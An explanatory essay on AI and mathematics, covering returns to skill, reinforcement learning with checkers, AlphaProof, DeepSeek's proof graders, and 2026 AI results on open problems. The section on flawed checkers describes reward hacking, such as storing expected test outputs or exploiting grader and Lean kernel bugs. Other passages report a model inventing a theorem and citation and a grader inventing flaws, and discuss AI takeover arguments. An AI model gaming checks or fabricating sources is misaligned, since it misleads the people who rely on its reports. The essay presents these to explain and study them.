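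Mathematicians also compete with each other, for credit and for jobs. Credit depends on relative skill because it goes mainly to whoever publishes a proof first. Anthropic published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis only a day after OpenAI did. American mathematicians faced more competition for jobs when their Soviet colleagues arrived. But a rival's work doesn't make a theorem harder to prove, and often makes it easier once published. Everyone can then use the theorem, whoever gets the credit.

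### Chess, Go and poker

Chess and Go reward skill steeply even though players face opponents. But neither game is noisy, so noise could still be what flattens the returns to skill.

Poker has noise and opponents, and players can't see each other's cards. In January 2017, Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. The match lasted 120,000 hands, and Libratus won convincingly. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt hands in mirrored pairs, so that one professional played against Libratus with the same cards Libratus held against another.

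Libratus learned mainly by playing against itself. It began with random play and kept shifting towards the choices that would have worked out better. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this process approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, even one who knows it in full. There is no such guarantee for games with more players, but in 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker after only eight days of training on a single server.

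It helps to compare these games with some activities where skill makes little difference or machines are not ahead:

| Activity | Opponents | Noise | Fast, exact simulation | Machines compared with the best people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | yes | no | yes | far ahead |
| Poker | yes | yes | yes | ahead |
| Noughts and crosses | yes | no | yes | level, since perfect play always draws |
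| Picking lottery numbers | no | yes | yes | level, since skill can't help |
| Forecasting world events | no direct ones | yes | no | about level |

Returns to intelligence can be steep even when there are opponents and the results are noisy, as in poker. They can also be steep when results don't accumulate, as in chess. But better choices have to improve the results reliably, which rules out the lottery, and there has to be room to play better than people already do, which rules out noughts and crosses.

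Fast, exact simulation affects how quickly a machine can become skilled, but it can't explain why the returns are steep. Strong chess players were beating weak ones long before there were computers, and a computer can simulate a lottery perfectly even though skill doesn't help anyone win it. In chess, as the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, a program can go back to an earlier position and try a different move, but in the real world it usually can't. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, surpassed everyone at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it took more than two decades, because each round of practice had to be safe enough for public roads.

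Machines can reach a high level without a simulator, as the forecasting bots have done. A large stock of reliable past answers can also substitute for a simulator. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, went far beyond earlier methods by learning from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured.

The second premise of the argument from mathematics is therefore too strong. Mathematics would probably reward skill steeply even with some noise and some opponents. Without them, success is much easier to recognize, since one checked proof is enough, while a poker match takes thousands of hands. Noise does the most harm when each attempt is slow or expensive, and opponents do the most when they can improve as fast as you do.

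### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman use unpredictability to argue against the fear that an AI system pursuing its own long-term goals would overpower humanity. They accept that AI will have much greater cognitive skills than people, but argue that the advantage shrinks as plans get longer, because beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. A strategy that depends on a long tree of moves and countermoves works in chess, but in the real world unexpected events soon make it useless.

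They imagine two companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The AI engineers would be extremely valuable, because a design or software can be judged on its own merits. They expect the AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any. They see the real contest as between an AI with long-term plans and people who use their own AI systems for short-term tasks.

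They add that training an AI for long-term planning is difficult. If each step has a 2% chance of leading to a dead end, a system rewarded only at the end will get that reward in 13% of attempts at a 100-step plan, and in about two of every billion attempts at a 1,000-step plan. Feedback along the way would help enormously, as checking every step helped Anna with her 500-step argument, but nobody can check whether the third year of a ten-year strategy was a success.

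Their evidence from human careers is less convincing. In data from Swedish army entrance tests, doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above, despite earning three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that long-term decisions depend less on cognitive skill. But in the same data, chief executives of larger companies scored higher, from 0.4 at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest. The data also include nobody far outside the human range, the same limitation Yudkowsky raised in his objection to Chollet.

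A reader of the essay replied that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that works, so the argument would have to rule out all of them. Another objection is that a good strategist doesn't have to foresee the future. She can keep money in reserve, choose plans that work in many different circumstances and respond to surprises faster than her rivals. A company can more than triple its size relative to its competitors in ten years, without a ten-year forecast, by gaining 1% on them every month.

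Barak and Edelman could answer that people with short-term AI systems would collect most of those monthly gains too. That is plausible if the person in charge doesn't slow the system down or overrule it when it is right. The forecasting tournaments can't settle this, because nearly all their questions are about the next few months. The precedent from chess is discouraging. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but that they know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer had anything to add.

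## How a reliable checker trains an AI system

The argument from mathematics holds that AI's gains in mathematics have the same causes as the steep returns to human skill. Of those causes, checking has the most direct link to AI, because a program that can judge answers can also train the system that produces them. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It works roughly like this:

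1. The model attempts the same problem several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely and attempts like the failures less likely.
4. Once the model solves a problem reliably, training moves on to harder ones.

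People don't have to write solutions for the model to copy, but the model must solve some problems on its own. Training therefore usually starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict large amounts of text, including mathematics.

### One group of eight attempts

A common version of the third step compares the attempts in a group with each other. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

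Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. The program then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction

A₁ ∇log π(y₁) + A₂ ∇log π(y₂) + … + Aₙ ∇log π(yₙ)

Here π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model produces attempt yᵢ, and ∇log π(yᵢ) is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

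Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Imagine a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of choosing a method that always works over one that never does. If it initially chooses the working method 25% of the time, one update (averaged over the group, with a step size of 1) raises that to about 34%. Real updates are far smaller. They also change billions of parameters at once, so practice on one problem affects how the model handles others.

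If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The most useful problems are those the model solves some of the time.

Even with a reliable checker, a model learns slowly. A model learning to predict text can learn from every word, but a checker gives a single bit of information after thousands or even millions of tokens (word fragments), according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the verdicts on that problem carry an average of about 0.011 bits each.

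### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined this kind of training with Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it builds a proof one tactic at a time. A tactic is a short command that turns the current goal into simpler ones. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, keeps a tree of the resulting positions and mostly explores the promising branches. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them, so it favours the one that looks hardest.

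The network first learned from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib. The main stage of training needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so another AI model translated about a million problems from ordinary language, each in many ways, producing about 80 million formal statements. This model translated only 60% of 50 Olympiad problems correctly on its first try. These errors mattered little for training, since a mistranslated statement is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

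The training program chose at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove each statement. It favoured problems that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after failures. AlphaProof trained its network to imitate the steps of proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted, along with some human steps from Mathlib. It discarded failed attempts and didn't use the group formula. Improving the network improved the search, which then found harder proofs to imitate. This stage took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

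When a problem still resisted, AlphaProof could train again for that problem alone. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof practised on these together with the original. Hubert and colleagues tested the system on past Olympiad problems other than geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates:

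| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the top row to the bottom, computing grows by a factor of 360,000, while the share of Olympiad problems solved less than doubles.

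Experts translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. For each one it solved, it trained on variants of the problem for two to three days. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Hubert and colleagues believe that no AI system had reached medal level before.

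Both problems that AlphaProof failed to solve were in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging things. It was also weakest in combinatorics on past Olympiads, solving 20% of those problems compared with 76% in number theory. The translator had done worst at combinatorics too, so AlphaProof may have had fewer realistic combinatorics problems to practise on.

### 5,000 attempts and one right answer

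A checker also helps after training has finished, because a system can make many attempts and keep one that the checker accepts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds in only 0.1% of its attempts (p = 0.001) has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one right answer in 5,000 independent attempts (k = 5,000).

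About 4,995 of the 5,000 attempts will be wrong, though, and only a checker can identify the right ones. Picking an attempt at random would succeed just once in 1,000 times. Choosing the most common answer also fails if any wrong answer appears more often than the right one, which appears only about five times.

The checker also has to be extremely reliable. If an AI system produces about five right answers and 5,000 wrong ones, a checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept about five right answers and 50 wrong ones. An accepted answer then has only a 9% chance of being right. For that chance to reach 99%, the checker can accept no more than about one in 100,000 wrong answers. Lean's kernel can meet that standard, apart from the occasional bug, but few other checkers can.

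### Training on proofs in ordinary language

Formal checking accounts for only part of AI's progress in mathematics. AI systems also write proofs in ordinary language, and many published results, including some of OpenAI's, had no complete Lean proof when they came out. According to Torres, the mathematician Terence Tao describes a range from proofs that people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean, and he puts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at the Lean-only end.

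Readers can't tell from the form of a published proof how the model learned to write it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has described its training in detail, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published much less about theirs.

The simplest way to reward a model is to compare its final answer with a known one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year this method took language models from poor results to near-perfect scores in contests that grade only the answer. But a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to compare. Models trained this way still wrote many invalid proofs and often judged wrong proofs to be valid.

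DeepSeek therefore trained a model to grade proofs. Experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. The grader could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score but inventing the flaws it reported, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether those flaws were real. The average quality score that the second model gave the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

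DeepSeek then used the grader to reward a model that writes proofs. Part of the reward depended on how accurately the model assessed its own proof, so training favored finding and fixing mistakes before finishing. As the proofs improved, the remaining errors became harder to spot. DeepSeek therefore graded each new proof many times and trained the grader further on the flaws that the second model confirmed. In the last two rounds, this process needed no human labels.

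For the hardest problems, the finished system starts with 64 candidate proofs, grades each one 64 times and revises the best for up to 16 rounds. It stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

So AI can make large gains without formal checking, at least on contest problems. It still needs a checker, and DeepSeek could build one because experts largely agree on which proofs are valid. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that approval from a learned grader is weaker evidence than approval from a proof assistant's kernel. The difference matters most for open problems, where there is no known solution to compare against.

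### Does the training add new ability?

Training with a checker makes models much more likely to solve a problem on the first try. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also lets them solve problems they couldn't solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. This measure doesn't account for the difficulty of picking out the right attempt. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

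Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its average success rate with one attempt is 3.5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises A to 60% and lowers B to zero, the average for one attempt rises to 30%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' solutions were ones the base models were already fairly likely to produce. They concluded that the training makes existing reasoning more reliable and adds nothing fundamentally new. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. For 24 of 25 school-level problems that one base model rarely solved, the researchers found at least one valid solution among its answers.

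Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even as its pass@256 falls. If even one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the model would probably solve it within 256 attempts anyway, so more practice on that problem can hardly raise pass@256. The extra practice can still make the model's solutions less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. In their experiment, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, first-try accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

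When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their method penalizes every wrong attempt, even when the whole group fails, so the model moves away from approaches that keep failing. A refined version raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME, an American school contest, from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the improvement was less than half a percentage point. The model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, since a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256.

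Cai and colleagues got larger gains with help from a teacher. They gave each model a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, then trained it with a checker. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher may have supplied the new ideas, so this is better evidence that checking can make new methods reliable than that it can lead to new ones.

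Two studies looked for changes inside the models. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic mistakes in a small model's solutions and tested how well a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity. Detection didn't improve during training, which they take as evidence that the model's reasoning hadn't changed. But the model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128, so the results don't rule out a small gain in ability. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, but a model could develop such features without solving any new problems.

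Training can remove a model's abilities as well as strengthen them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating three goals separately: keeping rare solutions, making common ones reliable and finding new ones. Its method did better than standard training mostly because the trained model could still solve more of the problems that the base model could solve.

All these experiments used fairly small models and short training runs. AlphaProof trained for much longer. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with very little search, a result earlier versions couldn't match even with vastly more. This suggests training with a checker can add ability if it goes on long enough and the problems are varied enough.

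The distinction between reliability and new ability matters less for long problems. If Anna and Ben's argument had 5,000 steps instead of 500, Anna, at 99% accuracy per step, would have about a 1 in 10²² chance of getting it all right, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. Ben, at 99.9%, would probably succeed within a few hundred attempts. A model that improves from Anna's accuracy to Ben's has only become more reliable at each step, but it can now solve problems that it couldn't in practice solve before.

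### Tasks that a model can practise

According to Wei's verifier's law, AI will master whatever is easy to check. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it repeatedly and in parallel from exactly the same starting point.

Lean and most programming tasks fit this description. AlphaProof's software can save any position in a proof and return to it, and a thousand coding agents can each work on a copy of the same program. Training takes many attempts. Even the modest experiment by Chen and colleagues used more than a million.

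Patel's main example is using a computer to shop or book events. Checking whether an order went through is easy, yet AI had improved at these tasks much more slowly than at mathematics or coding. He thinks one reason is that a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites for practice, but this takes a lot of work. Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies itself.

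No such copy exists for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. One attempt can take years, and nobody can rerun it with a single decision changed to see what made the difference. A person can learn a lot from one failed campaign, but a model that gets a single bit from each attempt can't. Patel suggests that models might learn more from each experience or, much more speculatively, practise in simulations of the world that they build themselves. AI companies are also betting that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks.

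### When a model satisfies a flawed checker

Training raises the probability of whatever the checker accepts, whether or not it is what people wanted. Suppose the tests for a programming exercise try only three inputs. A program that stores the three expected outputs will pass without solving the problem. If the model writes a program like this in 1% of its attempts, and its real attempts at a solution pass 5% of the time, the program with stored outputs is 20 times as likely to earn a reward each time it appears. Training will make such programs more common even if the model has no intention to cheat, and they may make up most of its attempts before it learns to solve the exercise properly.

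Learned graders are easier to exploit than fixed rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested several on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. One specialized grader rejected 14% of the right answers, and about 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong. For a small general-purpose model, about a third of the accepted answers were wrong. A model in training makes so many attempts that it is likely to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the rewards then teach it to produce more of them.

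A checker can also reward a model for how it formats its answer. On many mathematics benchmarks, the checker looks for the final answer in a marked box. When Chen and colleagues accepted a right answer in any box, the base model scored higher on every benchmark. Part of the apparent gain from a short training run may therefore come from learning where to put the answer.

To guard against false proofs, AlphaProof's software rejected any step that used `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and ran every finished proof through standard Lean to confirm that it relied only on the three usual axioms. A bug in Lean's kernel could get past both checks. If a system in training found a bug like the one behind the Collatz "disproof", it could earn a reward for any statement, true or false. AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove statements, which offers one way to notice such a bug,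 because Lean should never accept both a proof and a disproof of the same statement.

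## What AI has proved and what a proof leaves undone

Contest problems have known solutions, so a high score on them doesn't show that an AI system can do research. In 2026, AI systems began to answer questions that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. The companies that built them announced most of these results, and often left out how many other problems the systems had tried and what the attempts cost. A few tests by outside mathematicians include those figures.

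### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof tests AI on problems from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians have solved the problems but not published the solutions, so no model can have read them. The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial in which anyone could send in answers. OpenAI took part, and for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*.

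The second batch, in June, was much stricter. As Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch*, the organizers ran every system themselves. Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages, and several leading models had already failed to solve it in 30 minutes. Four systems had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on its own. University teams built the other three, which were harnesses (programs that call existing models many times). Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote them.

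Seven of the ten problems each got at least one solution that the referees judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Two more got a solution that needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry.

The quality was uneven. One system solved a problem about randomly disturbed equations by a new route that impressed the referees. Three systems solved another problem by adapting a published paper by the mathematician who set the problem, and two of them didn't cite it. On the metric geometry problem, GPT-5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper that doesn't contain it.

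The early screening made this batch harder for AI than a random set of research problems. But every problem had a short proof, and an open problem may not have one.

A third batch followed in October, with new problems and a new scoring system. First Proof (2026) gives the results for the leading harness, ProofCouncil, and for OpenAI's model alone:

| Batch and system | Problems solved | Total cost |
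|---|---|---|
| June, GPT-5.5 Pro alone | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| June, ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | $3,186 |
| October, GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| October, ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |

Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the grading changed between them. Comparisons within a batch are safer. The referees still found the writing weak in October and thought only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

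Max Weinreich, a mathematician who wants his colleagues to reject AI altogether, objects that AI companies help pay for First Proof. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), he adds that some of the money went to research grants for the referees. Blind grading limits how much this could have led referees to favour one company over another, but it doesn't prevent leniency towards AI in general. The solutions and the referees' reports are public, so readers can check them for such leniency.

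### From unit distances to Navier–Stokes

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows barely faster than n, and in particular that for any ε > 0 it eventually stays below n^(1+ε). The disproof shows that for some fixed c > 0, there are arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with more than n^(1+c) such pairs.

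In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of the problems, didn't know about, and that the executive deleted the post. AI later did solve some of the problems, but many of these were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. Bloom therefore had good reason to be wary, but he regards the unit distance result as a watershed because the problem was famous and many mathematicians had published partial results on it.

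In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5 to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point to a new one whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. It says that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. Alpöge's map, in three dimensions, can be reversed near every point but not as a whole. Weinreich points out that the counterexample is easy to verify by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week.

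OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations reportedly took up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). Sergiu Klainerman, who studies equations of this kind, finds the proof technically impressive but thinks we learn little from it about real fluids. The solutions it constructs are extremely complicated, and he suspects they are too unstable to occur in a real fluid. He would rather know whether fluids stay smooth for all but a small exceptional set of starting conditions, which neither people nor AI can yet answer.

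### Four thousand problems and 372 results

In its 6 October release, OpenAI included an unusually useful figure, the number of problems it had tried. The numbers below are from Leech and colleagues, who counted the results as of 10 October. I rounded the shares to whole problems where necessary.

| | Number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Groups of results | 372 | 9.3% |
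| Full solutions (63% of the groups) | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases only (27%) | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate (42%) | about 156 | 3.9% |

The model therefore fully solved about one problem in 17. Some of those problems were among the hardest in their fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought of the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function as science fiction. Roman Sauer, another mathematician in the collection, found one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two otherwise unrelated problems.

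The figure of 234 may still fall. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, which ruined the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs, and more than half of the results had no complete Lean certificate.

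The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000, but that figure covers only successful attempts. If failures cost as much on average, 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. That is still cheap for an answer to an open research question, but it excludes the cost of building the model and the cost of proving the theorem on the zeta function, which needed a different and probably much more expensive procedure.

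### What unreported failures hide

A list of solved problems is weak evidence of a system's ability unless we also know how many problems it tried. Suppose one company's system solves 20 of the 25 problems it tries, and another's solves 20 of 1,000. If both companies announce only their successes, the systems look equally good, although one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 2%.

Repeated attempts distort the reported cost in the same way. If a system solves a problem once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $300, the company can truthfully say that the solution cost $300, even though it will have spent $6,000 on average.

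*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists other gaps in the public record, partly following Terence Tao. Companies often don't disclose how much mathematicians guided the system, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. They also rarely try different models on the same problems, so nobody can tell when AI first became able to solve those problems.

OpenAI's October release is better than most in this respect, but the company published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. That describes only the attempts that worked; there may have been several failed attempts at the same problem.

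Even a complete success rate depends on who chose the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier reported a rate of 45%. The lower rate of 6% or 9% doesn't mean that the model got worse, since a list of 4,000 problems probably includes many that are harder or less suitable for AI. There is also no human rate to compare it with, because mathematicians don't publish lists of the problems they gave up on.

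### A better model or more attempts?

These results could reflect a more capable model or just many attempts. The best evidence comes from a test by Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five models each had one attempt, with a budget of $300, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

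GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Two successes alone would be weak evidence, but Adamczewski and Bloom then let GPT-6 Astra retry those two conjectures. It resolved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models had failed in all eight of their attempts at the same two. Luck can't plausibly explain that difference, so the newer model was more able on these problems.

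More attempts, some with bigger budgets, brought the total to five conjectures. One of the additional three was a question Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as {3, 5, 6, 7}. The first n powers of two also form such a set, and the largest of them is 2^(n−1). Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it needn't be in two of four attempts, and the cheaper of the two successful attempts cost $405.

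The extra attempts were expensive. The first run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per conjecture resolved, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per conjecture resolved. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. If each had had a 5% chance of success, the chance of all 172 failing would have been about 1 in 7,000. Some of the conjectures might still be resolved after hundreds of attempts, but using a better model looks cheaper.

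The First Proof results are similar. In October GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven problems. The ProofCouncil harness solved nine but spent 52 times as much, while MerLean, another harness that used GPT-6 Astra, solved only four. More computing can help, but how a system uses it matters too.

An earlier project shows why it matters what counts as a solution. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for every problem tried, each of the nine cost about $12,000. But Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. Each of those four would then have cost about $26,000.

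So ability seems to explain most of the recent gains, with repeated attempts helping a little on problems at the limit of what a model can do. A modest success rate is also valuable when a model can try many problems quickly. A mathematician who spent one week on each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems would need about 77 years.

### From a first proof to a textbook

All these figures count proofs. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao argues that a proof is only the first of five things mathematicians want when they set out to solve a problem:

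1. Somebody generates a proof.
2. Somebody verifies that it is correct.
3. Somebody explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand.
4. The mathematical community digests and accepts it.
5. It becomes canonical, meaning that mathematicians restate it in its most natural form, find the right proof and teach it as part of the subject.

In the past, the first stage was usually so hard that anyone who solved a famous problem had probably understood something new and could explain it. Tao thinks AI breaks this link. He expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, with unread ones piling up at each later stage. Journals, prizes and hiring committees all operate on the assumption that proofs are scarce.

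The later stages then limit the speed of the whole process. In June, 30 referees met for two days to grade First Proof's 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, one expert would need more than four working years to grade OpenAI's 722 papers. The real figure would be higher, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and one of OpenAI's papers is 199 pages long.

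AI can speed up some of this work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents formalized Alessandro Masullo's 940-page manuscript in Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis it was meant to prove.

Explanation is harder to automate. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often give too much detail on trivial steps and too little on the interesting ones, and the First Proof referees made the same complaint. He expects this to improve but worries that the writing could become too smooth. Readers can usually see where a human author struggled with a step, so they know where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a difficult paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers.

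The geometer William Thurston expressed a view similar to Tao's in a 1994 essay. He wrote that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, not by meeting a quota of theorems. By that measure, a theorem that nobody understands is of very little value so far, however hard it was to prove.

### Does an unreadable proof count?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share. They argue that a scientist usually has to trust other people's data, while a mathematician can in principle work through a proof and see for herself that the theorem is true, but only if the proof is intelligible.

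Ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. The usual reason given for trusting them anyway is that someone could turn them into formal proofs, so many mathematicians regard the formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think AI should make them reconsider. A computer can check a formal proof that no person understands, and such a proof lacks the ideas that mathematicians have always passed on to one another.

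The argument about trust is the weaker part. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the Riemann proof with an independent kernel instead of taking Anthropic's word for it. They still have to trust the software, but most mathematicians also rely on theorems outside their specialities without checking them, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge.

Their argument about understanding is stronger. Kevin Buzzard said after the announcement that mathematicians don't yet know why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Tao had already argued that people should treat a proof as incomplete if no human can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. But "empty" is too strong, because Schoenfeld's bound on the primes no longer depends on assuming the hypothesis, and that would be true even if nobody ever understood the proof.

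### Looking for the ideas

Klainerman also thinks mathematics is about understanding, but he is more hopeful about AI's proofs. He would like to take an interesting one, identify its essential ideas and develop them into methods that work elsewhere. His example is Niels Henrik Abel's proof that no general formula using roots can solve the equation of degree five. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of the solutions to explain why. His theory transformed algebra, and mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof.

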